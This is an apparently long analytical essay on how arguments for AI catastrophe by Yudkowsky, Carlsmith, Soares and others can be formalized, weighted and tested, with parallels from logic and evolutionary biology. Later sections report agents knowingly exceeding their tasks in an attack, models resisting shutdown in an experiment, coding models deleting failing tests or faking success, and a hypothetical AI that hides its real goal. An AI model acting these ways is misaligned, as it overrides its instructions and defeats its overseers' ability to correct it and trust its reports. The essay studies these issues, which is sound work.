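Yudkowsky had resisted being summarized well before Chalmers asked. When MIRI published the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he put a note at the top asking readers not to call any of his points "main" or "key", and to write "Eliezer replied that" rather than "Eliezer's main reply is". He explained, as he had also complained to Ngo, that what he stresses depends on where each listener is stuck. In earlier years he had spent his time on whether superintelligence was possible at all, whether high intelligence was compatible with any goal, and instrumental convergence. By 2021 most people around Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, were stuck on other things. He admitted that he looked evasive early in the conversation, because he had prepared for what he guessed were Ngo's sticking points and didn't always answer Ngo's questions.

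This is a fair request to make of someone reporting a conversation. If a surgeon spends a whole appointment reassuring a patient about the anaesthetic, an observer would be wrong to report that the case for operating rests on the anaesthetic. But the surgeon can still write down her reasons for operating, which are the same whatever a patient worries about. Chalmers had asked Yudkowsky what the conclusion depends on, and the answer to that is also the same for every listener.

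Bensinger's reply is a better defence, because many sound beliefs rest on evidence that nobody would arrange in a chain. A historian may be sure from the paper, ink, spelling and a misdated holiday that a letter is forged, and she would stay fairly sure if the paper turned out to be genuine. But she should be able to say roughly how much each clue contributes, and she should become less sure when one fails, because otherwise her belief no longer depends on the clues.

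By this standard, Bensinger gave a fair but incomplete account of a cumulative case. He listed the evidence at length, with dozens of references, but did not say how much weight any of it should carry. He is right that people weigh the evidence differently, but each person could still state their own weights. Chalmers might have got further by asking Yudkowsky which single piece of evidence would lower his confidence most if it turned out to be wrong.

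### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the premises of his argument. He wrote his report as part of a team at Open Philanthropy. According to his *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the team wanted a thoughtful outsider to be able to follow the staff's reasoning about AI, even without trusting the staff, and either accept it or say where it went wrong.

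Soares was such a reader, though not an outsider. In *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies, he called the report clear and well-reasoned and accepted its general framing, but thought its estimate was much too low. Carlsmith defines the systems in question as ones that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

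| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
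| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

The products are correct. Carlsmith's six figures multiply to 5.1 percent and Soares's to 69.0 percent. The columns aren't quite comparable, because Soares used his own idea of a dangerous system instead of Carlsmith's definition. Still, the table shows where they disagree. If Carlsmith accepted Soares's figures for only the third and fifth premises, his estimate would rise from 5 to 27 percent.

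On the third premise, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deployed a system, and thought that liability and regulation would make companies wary of systems they weren't sure about. Soares expected chaos, and imagined a team that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer show up in tests. Carlsmith replied that such a discovery would cause far more alarm. Soares added that alignment only has to be too hard to finish between when one team has a sufficiently capable AI and when somebody deploys one. It need not be harder than every past technical problem.

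On the fifth premise, Soares thought that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so the world would probably get no warning. He also thought it would waste any warning it got. He called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks, and bet that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling", but noted that the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also evidence of how societies react. He said he had been thinking about raising his figure for this premise. People can look for evidence on each of these points, which they could not easily do for the bare difference between 5 and 69 percent.

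### When multiplying misleads

Soares also objected to the format. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to pick probabilities near the middle, and a long enough list of middling probabilities makes anything look unlikely. At 50 percent each, three steps give 12.5 percent and six give 1.6 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worried that the number of steps had largely produced it. Even at 90 percent each, six steps give only 53 percent. To be 90 percent sure of the conclusion, a person would have to be about 98 percent sure of every step, and many people hesitate to give a figure that high.

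Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and gave each a probability of 50 percent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast, Trump had survived four, so his chance was 25 percent on Silver's figures but 74 percent on prediction markets. This gap is better evidence of a mistake than Trump's eventual win, because it suggests that the last two stages became much more likely once he had survived the first four. Events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low initial figure might have been reasonable.

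Multiplying probabilities is valid in itself, because the probability that several things are all true is always the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both, and so on. People can ignore the earlier events only if the events are independent, as with coin tosses. Yudkowsky thinks people often forget to condition on the earlier stages or, when they remember, fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if those stages really happened.

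Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Yudkowsky is broadly right about AI. If he is right, each of six steps has a 95 percent chance of coming true, and if he is wrong, each has a 45 percent chance. In either case, the steps are independent of each other. At the outset, each step is 60 percent likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. But each step that comes true is evidence that Yudkowsky is right, which makes the next step more likely. The probabilities to multiply are therefore 60, 69, 78, 85, 90 and 92 percent, which give 23 percent. Carlsmith's best guess was that a shared factor of this kind, which he called "Eliezer is right about stuff", links his premises.

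Yudkowsky lists two more errors. People treat a stage as required when the same outcome could happen another way, and they avoid assigning extreme probabilities. The second error also gives a motivated sceptic a reason to add stages.

His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was much more likely than the rest. A reader who defended Yudkowsky noted that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance of getting a body frozen and keeping it that way. If that went well, it might be because cryonics had become a large and successful business, which would also improve the odds of revival. Adjusting some thirty probabilities for links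 like this is very hard. But other readers disliked the name, because it lets people dismiss any estimate made in stages without finding a mistake in it. One former participant in a forecasting tournament said the best forecasters there had used the method all the time.

A critic of Carlsmith has to say which of the three mistakes he made, because he warned about all of them in the report. He conditioned each premise on the earlier ones, and said that assuming the second and third made the fourth a lot more likely. He thought he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He also wrote a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also gives about 5 percent. This agreement is weak evidence in his favour. If a habit of choosing middling numbers had produced the original result, halving the number of premises should have raised it, but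 Carlsmith deliberately kept his figures consistent.

Soares tried the same comparison on himself. He had got 77 percent from the three-premise version and correctly guessed that he would get a lower figure from the six-premise one. The demonstration is neat, but he was its only subject and he knew what result he expected.

Carlsmith had also inverted his premises, which gave a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. This did not reassure Soares, because in that version humanity is safe if any one of the original premises fails, so middling probabilities raise the chance of survival. He suggested also writing survival as an outcome that requires several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is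 22.5 percent. Carlsmith found this helpful but pointed out that humanity might survive without all three, since a not very competent field might still solve an easy problem. Treating an optional stage as required is one of the errors Yudkowsky described, and here it makes catastrophe look more likely instead of less.

Carlsmith answers that some arguments need many things to be true and others don't. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a tiny probability. He thinks it takes "a kind of discriminating taste" to divide an argument into the right number of parts. That seems right, so anyone formalizing an argument needs some of the hard-to-state judgement that Yudkowsky says formal versions leave out. But once Carlsmith has chosen his six parts, Soares can see them and propose others.

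Carlsmith never thought the figure was precise. It varied between about 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and using low and high guesses for each premise gave anything from 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent, but the note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. In November 2025, as he left to work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That claim has no deadline or list of premises, so it isn't simply an update of the 2021 figure. He has moved towards Soares, but neither statement shows that he did so because the six steps had misled him.

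### Adding up evidence

Philosophers of religion have long argued about cases made of many separate considerations. Antony Flew complained in 1966 that failed arguments for God's existence don't add up to a successful one, just as ten leaky buckets won't hold water if one won't. Richard Swinburne answered that leaky buckets jammed together can hold water if their holes don't line up. In *The Existence of God* (1979) he distinguished arguments that make a conclusion more probable than it was from arguments that make it more probable than not. He held that several arguments that each raise the probability a little can together make the conclusion likely.

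A case like this can be exact without being deductive. Its author states how likely the conclusion seemed at the start and then, for each piece of evidence, how many times likelier that evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Suppose someone begins with a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default, which is odds of 1 to 9. She has four independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the conclusion is true. Multiplying the odds by 3 four times gives 81 to 9, or 90 percent. If a critic shows that one piece has no bearing on the conclusion, her estimate should fall to 75 percent. Bensinger's defence likewise implies that refuting one line of argument should weaken the case without ending it.

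The calculation makes catastrophe look too likely if the pieces of evidence aren't independent. If all four are versions of a single comparison with evolution, she should multiply by 3 only once, and her confidence should be 25 percent. Carlsmith's method has the opposite weakness, since overlooking links between his premises usually makes catastrophe look too unlikely.

One of Bensinger's lines of evidence shows how a critic could use such a list. He quotes Yudkowsky's report that MIRI had looked for and failed to find a consistent design for an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. That failure supports pessimism only if MIRI would have been less likely to fail on a fairly easy problem. If Thornley is right that MIRI considered only agents with complete preferences, its researchers would probably have failed either way. The factor for this evidence should then be close to 1 instead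 of 3, and a believer who had counted it among her four should lower her confidence from 90 percent to about 75.

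## Whether informal claims have been held to account by events

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had failed to revise their views in light of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. GPT-4 could answer moral questions sensibly, and it usually did what its users meant rather than what they had literally typed. Barnett wrote that the three should therefore probably think alignment easier than they once had. Their position was that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values, and that they had never doubted it would understand those values. Nobody had agreed on a rule for deciding who was right, so the two sides had to argue about what essays up to sixteen years old had meant.

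### What GPT-4 counts against

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He was interested in whether people can get usable judgements out of an AI, which might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. He argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to give a computer any function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 seemed well on the way to being such a function, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether that outcome is good.

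The oldest disputed text is Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a man in a wheelchair wants to get his mother out of a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes whatever he specifies more likely to happen but can't take instructions in English. He sets it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

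In May 2024, after people had cited the parable against him, Yudkowsky put a note above it. He said that his point was how much information has to go into a machine's goals, and that the example wasn't about an AI. In a longer reply, he used an illustrative figure of 13,333 bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question, and said that anything from a hundred to a billion would pose about the same problem. He had not been arguing there that these bits were hard to put in, much less that a superintelligence would fail to know them.

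The parable supports him on that point. The pump has no beliefs, so it can't fail by misunderstanding, and he wrote that a safe genie must "share the same values". But the parable also supports Barnett, because the man's trouble is that he can't write his own judgement into the machine. If he could connect the pump to GPT-4, he could have it avoid any future that GPT-4 rated badly, which would include the explosion.

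One reader summarized Barnett's idea as a line of code that has the machine ask GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary. A defender of MIRI replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody would call progress on alignment. Another reader thought this comparison unfair, since a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the situation, while a language model can be part of the machine. The machine still has to have the goal of following the answers, and the answers have to stay sound when a very capable system searches for outcomes that score well.

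### Two difficulties in the same texts

Yudkowsky's exchange with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard is harder to classify. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard complained in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky cared more about "dramatic effect" than truth. He thought a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecule for a smiling person.

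In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that any set of labelled photographs fits a vast number of concepts. If none of the photographs shows a molecular smiley face, they don't determine whether it counts as a smile. He said that novices think the problem is to coerce an AI into doing what they want, whereas the real problem is "one of communication". That favours Barnett. But Yudkowsky then supposes that Hibbard conveys exactly the right concept of a smile. The AI behaves well while it is weak, but once it is superintelligent it rips off people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and starts copying them. So communicating the concept isn't enough, which favours MIRI's reading, although even here the AI cares about exactly what Hibbard specified, and his mistake was to specify smiles.

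Barnett also quotes MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, where MIRI wrote that a system has to pursue the goals people intended, not just be smart enough to work them out. It also called it implausible that anyone could write out those intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and suggested having machines learn them from data, as they learn to recognize cats. In a talk that year, Soares said the critical work was mostly in designing this learning process and connecting its result to the part of the AI that chooses actions.

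MIRI had therefore said, years before GPT-4, that understanding human values would not make an AI care about them, so it did not invent its reply to Barnett afterwards. It had also expected those values to be hard to specify, and GPT-4 is evidence that this is easier than MIRI expected. Bensinger has since written that MIRI should have been "more explicit about the importance of inner alignment", the problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal its designers intended.

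The old texts are less clear about timing. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger argued that programmers can't leave the question of values to a superintelligence, because they have to write its goals while it is still too simple to understand them. GPT-4 understood a good deal before it was powerful enough to take over, so designers can try to point an AI at concepts it already has. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected language understanding to arrive only just before AGI. He notes that in 2010 Yudkowsky approved of someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". A reader pointed out that the remark came with a comparison to chess, in which programs took a few decades to get from making legal moves to beating grandmasters. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT-4's command of language so early, and that this changed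 some of their models of AI.

How much the concession matters depends on how someone had divided the difficulty between specifying human values and making an AI care about them. Suppose that in 2016 a pessimist gave people a 30 percent chance of doing the first in time and a 10 percent chance of then doing the second, for a 3 percent chance of success. If GPT-4 raises the 30 to 90, the chance of success triples, but only to 9 percent. Barnett would be right that the pessimist should be more hopeful, and MIRI would be right that the outlook was still bleak. Soares says he has long thought that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all. MIRI didn't publish rough figures in 2016, so people have had to infer them from a story about a burning building.

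The remaining disagreement is about the 10 percent. One defender of MIRI's view wrote that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with wrong ideas about chemistry makes bad predictions, so training corrects it, but an AI can be good at chemistry whatever it wants. A critic replied that training can penalize bad conduct just as it penalizes errors. In response, the defender imagined an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and has worked out that its programmers want diamonds. It makes diamonds to further its own goal, and training can't distinguish it from an AI that values diamonds for themselves. If this is right, GPT-4's good behaviour hardly tests the claim about caring, and anyone who makes that claim needs to say what evidence would test it.

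A critic asked Yudkowsky whether either of two outcomes would contradict his theory. In the first, a model as able as a person in the top 1 percent, and capable of pursuing goals for months, follows instructions as intended and lets people shut it down. In the second, AI research leads to nanotechnology that can copy a strawberry cell by cell, shops sell the copies, and everyone is still alive. A yes or no would have been more useful to readers than another interpretation of the parable.

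### Eight percent against sixteen

Yudkowsky has also made a numerical forecast with a deadline. In November 2021 he was arguing with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to transform the economy more gradually than Yudkowsky did. They looked for a disagreement that events would settle fairly soon, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

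Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Forecasters on Metaculus had earlier given about 8 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

Christiano said in advance that if an AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Yudkowsky would also get one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two, for having thought the event twice as likely. A reader who had trusted the two men equally would then favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won, the same reader would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one, because Christiano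 had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84 percent.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Christiano later confirmed that a prediction market on the question should resolve yes.

The agreed rule was still open to dispute. Yudkowsky had said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's terms required an AI that was built before the contest and worked within its time limits. One reader thought at first that OpenAI's result did not yet meet the terms. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano attributed most of the confusion to the difference between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO".

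Under Christiano's rule, the hardest problem was usually problem 6, but it was problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This was the case in 2024, when Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6 but failed on problem 3. The system also took longer than contestants are allowed. The result did not count against Christiano's 4 percent forecast, even though the system had solved the problem that people found hardest, which only five contestants solved. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, which both companies' models missed. Christiano had said that he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems.

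The result is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's and Christiano's wider views. Christiano described the forecast as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said that theorem proving had too little history to show a trend and too little investment to show how AI advances where many companies compete. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. Yudkowsky had thought gold unlikely too, putting the chance at 16 percent. Another reader had put it at 30 percent and, when asked why, cited only an intuition that gold would be easier than most people thought. That reader beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

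If someone thought Christiano's wider view four times as likely as Yudkowsky's, a full bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view would raise its share of the probability from 20 to 33 percent. But this update would be justified only if the two forecasts had followed from the wider views, and after the result one reader admitted to having lost track of which models had produced the disagreement. The forecasts also weren't about alignment.

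Better tests were hard to find. Yudkowsky named several events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends and someone spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but he noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end of the world was close.

### Checking a list of 43 reasons

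In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. In 2026 a LessWrong writer who is not an alignment researcher went back through the list. The writer read the early responses and later research, asked better-informed people for comments, and ticked the points that needed little discussion. Where a point seemed to imply something about present models, the writer compared it with how those models behave.

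The writer still agreed with most of the list, but a tick usually meant that the writer agreed with the reasoning, not that a prediction had come true. The table gives some of the verdicts, along with any objections from commenters.

| Claim in the list | Writer's verdict | Commenters' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Current training offers no general way to give an AI chosen inner properties | Agrees | Some readers said the same of today's models |
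| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Probably wrong, since governments could stop it for more than two years | Restraint by the leading powers only delays the danger |
| Training an AI to solve problems we want solved also makes it able to solve ones we don't | Wrong where it matters, since training on one skill improves that skill much faster than others | Skill at software and AI research is already a dangerous ability |
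| People can't check the plans of an AI that surpasses them | Wrong, since AIs that outdo people at security work can still explain what they did | An AI trying to deceive people would be harder to check |
| Fast gains in ability may break many safeguards at once | Not yet tested, because gains have been gradual | Danger could rise suddenly even if ability rises smoothly |
| Highly capable AI will tend to resist correction | Undecided, though present agents accept new instructions | They may resist once they are more coherent |

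Commenters objected most successfully to the writer's treatment of Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to use training to point an AI at particular things in the world, as opposed to shallow functions of its sensory data and rewards. The writer had compared this claim to dismissing language models as mere predictors of the next word, and imagined a sceptic watching an AI build a vast structure around the sun and asking whether it was only optimizing its sensory data. Commenters replied that Yudkowsky meant an AI may well come to care about things in the world, but people can't reliably choose which. The writer agreed to remove the passage, admitting that it was "arguing against a strawman".

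Yudkowsky illustrated his argument about unwanted skills by saying that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A commenter said Yudkowsky meant that any AI able to do enough to protect the world would also be able to do things people don't want. He could not have meant that narrow skill is impossible, because chess programs only play chess. The essay's writer admitted misstating this in a comment but stood by the essay. The two then disagreed about how much training a model on software improves it at other work, such as law, a factual question that the writer said AI companies had surely measured.

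The writer's broader complaint was that most of the argument depends on phrases like "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution". That is fair, and it explains why so few of the 43 points could have been refuted by 2026. But it also weakens some of the refutations, because a claim too vague to confirm with present models is also hard to refute with them.

In the reassessment, Christiano's record looks better than Yudkowsky's. A week after the list appeared, Christiano agreed with about half of it and disputed much of the rest. The writer credits him with foreseeing that companies would train AIs on many short tasks, and that early advances in science would come from people working closely with them. Yudkowsky usually argues in his defence that someone can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. The writer replies that people who predicted the path well also disagree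 with Yudkowsky about the landing. One commenter thought Christiano's lead was small and brought up the Olympiad.

The writer also wished that Yudkowsky had predicted how far research into the inner workings of AI would get, and a commenter found that he had. In September 2022, Yudkowsky set up a prediction market on whether anyone would, by the end of 2026, find a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science researchers in 2006. The commenter said Yudkowsky's trades pushed the probability down to 25 percent. People may still disagree about what counts as unfamiliar, but he did make a forecast about his own subject with a deadline.

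### Behaviour that both sides claim

Yudkowsky accepts that predictions made in advance deserve credit. In a conversation with Ngo, he counted the abilities of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction". The same standard can apply to what models did in 2026.

The attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is the most awkward case for Barnett. The agents described the attack as outside their intended task and carried on, which looks like the gap between knowing and caring that MIRI describes. Optimists can answer that the agents were too eager to finish an assigned task and had no hostile aim of their own. But Soares had described a similar failure in his 2017 talk, in which the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.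 In 2023 Barnett wrote that he did not expect near-future AIs to "fail dramatically" at that task or anything functionally similar. The attack counts against him if it is similar enough, but he had not said how to judge similarity. It would count in MIRI's favour only if someone there had predicted roughly how often capable agents would knowingly exceed their instructions, and said what lower rate would have surprised them.

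Agents are usually easier to redirect than the old arguments suggested. The 2026 reassessment reports that they accept changed instructions halfway through a job without resisting. Optimists take this as evidence that correction is a manageable problem, while a pessimistic commenter replied that systems aren't yet coherent enough to resist. Each side can also cite part of Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment, in which the most capable models usually resisted shutdown but mostly complied when told to. A pessimist could have made a prediction by naming a level of ability, such as finishing month-long projects alone, at which at least one agent in ten would resist even after an explicit instruction to comply. An optimist would have had to agree that such a rate would be bad news.

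Coding models have also become less likely to delete the tests that their programs fail, according to a commenter on the reassessment, who took this as a sign that training can make models care about whether a program works. Others noticed that models still often try to look successful, which suggests that training may have removed only the tricks that people catch. The two readings predict different results on tasks where cheating wasn't penalized during training. If cheating fell from 20 percent to 5 percent on the penalized tasks, a drop to about 6 percent on the others would support the first reading, while a rate still near 18 percent would support the second. Both sides could record their predictions before the next model comes out.

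## How similar disputes were settled in other sciences

The disputes over Yudkowsky's arguments are too recent for anyone to know how they will end. Logicians, biologists and economists have also argued about whether a formal version captured an informal idea, and some of those disputes are old enough that we can see who gave way and why.

### What Gödel wanted from a definition

In the early 1930s logicians had no exact definition of a calculation that a person can do by following rules, such as long division. The mathematician David Hilbert wanted a method of this kind for deciding whether any given formula in a basic system of logic is provable. Someone who found one could publish it without a general definition, but proving that none exists required defining what counts as a method.

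*The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) defines an effective method as one that consists of a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps. A person with pencil and paper must also be able to follow it without insight or ingenuity, and this requirement was the hard one to make exact.

The logician Alonzo Church proposed replacing the informal idea of calculation by rule with "λ-definability", which covers functions whose values can be found by repeatedly substituting symbols. In his notation, the number three is roughly an instruction to do something three times. Fellow logician Kurt Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and suggested writing down axioms for the generally accepted properties of calculation by rule and working from those. Church replied that if Gödel proposed any definition that seemed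 even partly satisfactory, he would prove that λ-definability covered it.

In 1936, Church published a second definition alongside λ-definability, based on recursive functions. Gödel had done more than anyone to develop that concept, so he wasn't just defending his own work against a rival's.

Alan Turing started from a person doing a sum on squared paper. The person can take in only a few symbols at a glance, and so has to count the digits to tell whether two long rows of nines are the same length. Turing also argued that the person can distinguish only a limited number of symbols and be in only a limited number of states of mind, and that the symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the person does next. Each step then amounts to reading a symbol, perhaps changing it, moving a little way along the paper and changing state, all of which a simple machine with a paper tape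 can do. Anyone who thinks people can calculate more by rule than Turing's machines can has to say which of these limits a person could exceed.

When Turing learned of Church's definition, he proved that it picks out exactly the same functions as his own. Gödel had rejected Church's definition but accepted Turing's equivalent one, and he later described Turing's analysis as correct "beyond any doubt". *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012) quotes Gödel's friend Hao Wang, who thought Gödel must have felt that only Turing had given persuasive arguments that the exact concept was adequate. Church similarly conceded in his review of Turing's paper that Turing's version had the advantage of making the match with the ordinary idea "evident immediately".

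The logician Emil Post objected that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Theorems about λ-definable functions could not show that these were all the functions a person can calculate by rule. The equivalence proofs gave some evidence for this, because several people starting from different ideas had arrived at the same class. But definitions can agree because they all leave out the same thing, so Gödel was right to want an argument that started from the informal idea.

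Turing's argument convinced most logicians. Church and Turing had each proved that the method Hilbert sought cannot exist, and in 1938 Hilbert and his co-author Wilhelm Ackermann removed a sentence from their textbook in which they had predicted such a method.

Researchers who formalize arguments about AI often leave out what Turing supplied, an argument that the formal definition matches the informal concept. The proofs by Turner and his colleagues are correct, for example, but they can't show that power as the theorems define it is the kind of power Bostrom and Omohundro were worried about. People who made the original argument can fairly ask for reasons to think it is. Logicians had an easier task, though, because they all shared the concept of calculation by rule and had thousands of undisputed examples of it.

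### The peacock's tail

The biologist Amotz Zahavi asked in 1975 why a peahen should believe a peacock's display when a poor-quality male would gain by passing himself off as a good one. His answer, the handicap principle, was that displays are reliable because they are a burden to the male. A long tail makes it harder to survive, so a male that survives with one has passed a test of his quality.

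Several biologists tried to turn this into a mathematical model, and John Maynard Smith pointed out a difficulty in 1976. Sons inherit the tail as well as the quality. Suppose that half of all young males are of good quality and half are poor, and that they survive at these rates:

| | Good males surviving | Poor males surviving | Share of survivors that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tail | 80% | 40% | 67% |
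| Long tail | 40% | 10% | 80% |

A female who chooses a long-tailed survivor is more likely to get a good male. But if her sons resemble their father in both tail length and quality, only 34 percent of them will survive, compared with 67 percent of the sons of a short-tailed male.

*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes three models from the late 1970s, none of which supported Zahavi's idea. In Maynard Smith's model, the idea failed even though daughters could inherit their father's quality without his tail. Richard Dawkins remarked that by Zahavi's logic, evolution should produce males with only one leg and one eye.

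Zahavi answered his critics in a two-page letter in 1977, complaining that their "simple mathematical models" left out how males vary their displays. He suggested that males adjust a display to their condition, and that the same display is a greater handicap for a weak male than for a strong one. A model that included this missing element won general acceptance only thirteen years later.

Grafen published that model in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). Each male chooses how much to advertise, and females see the advertisement but not his quality. Suppose, for example, that a male gains 10 units of reproductive success if females judge him to be high quality, and that each centimetre of tail reduces a strong male's success by 1 unit and a weak male's by 3. If females accept only males with tails of at least 5 centimetres, a strong male gains 10 units and loses 5 by growing one, so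 he does. A weak male would gain 10 and lose 15, so he doesn't. If each centimetre reduced both males' success by 1 unit, both would grow the tail and females could learn nothing from it.

Grafen proved that in any stable system of this general kind, signals are honest, costly, and more costly for worse males. He also explained that earlier models had failed because a male's strategy in them was either to advertise or not, regardless of his quality. Under that restriction, advertising "would certainly not spread".

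Some readers of a draft told Grafen that the games were his own invention and had little to do with Zahavi. He replied by restating the proof in a few plain sentences, which he said were "really just as convincing as all the mathematics". If females do well by trusting a signal, it must be honest. If weak males would otherwise benefit from faking it, something must make faking do them more harm than good. Maher recommends this kind of translation back into ordinary words, and it let readers compare the argument with Zahavi's for themselves.

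Maynard Smith publicly apologized to Zahavi for doubting him. Dawkins also changed his mind. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Math convinces Dawkins*, he noted that Maynard Smith had failed to find a model in which the handicap principle worked but had allowed that someone else might. Grose (2011), in *Modelling and the fall and rise of the handicap principle*, calls the story a battle between models.

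So far, the history mostly supports people who say that a formal version has missed their argument. A biologist who took the early models as a refutation would have rejected a good idea about honest signals, because the models had omitted the premise that makes it work. But the sceptics changed their minds when Grafen built a better model, after the verbal explanation in Zahavi's letter had failed to persuade them.

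### Whether Grafen's model was Zahavi's idea

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen vindicated a different idea from Zahavi's handicap principle. In their account, the principle holds that signals are honest because they are wasteful, and Zahavi later proposed a special kind of selection that favours waste. The idea in Zahavi's 1977 letter doesn't need waste, since each male puts as much into display as is worthwhile for him.

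Suppose we change the example so that a strong male loses nothing by growing his tail, while a weak male still loses 3 units per centimetre. A weak male who grew the strong male's 5 centimetres would lose 15 units to gain 10. That loss would keep weak males from faking the signal, so it is honest even though honest males lose nothing by it. Several theorists have proved that costs to honest signallers are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

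Grafen's wording encouraged the confusion. He wrote that all males bear higher costs "than they need" and that the signal is selected because it reduces its bearer's fitness, but he explained in the next sentence that it reduces only one part of fitness and more than makes up for this in another. Számadó, Zachar and Penn say in *A general signalling theory* (2025) that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. Two of the three also wrote the earlier critique, so this isn't an independent verdict. But *The handicap principle is an artifact* (2015) had already concluded that cost is only one of the factors that prevent deception, and probably not the most important.

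The critics seem right about what the mathematics supports. Their case for separating the model from Zahavi is weaker, because Grafen took his conditions from Zahavi's 1977 letter defending the handicap principle. It is fairer to say that Zahavi used one name for two ideas and that Grafen's model supported one of them.

Zahavi could have cleared this up by saying that Grafen's models did not capture his argument, but he didn't. In the book he later wrote with his wife, Avishag, they gave the models a single sentence, which said that the models showed the handicap principle to be sound and generally applicable. Penn and Számadó stress how little attention this is, and say that Zahavi never agreed that Grafen's version was what he mainly had in mind. Still, the Zahavis welcomed the models, even though they wrote in the same book that waste is the very thing that makes an advertisement reliable,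 and the models don't require waste.

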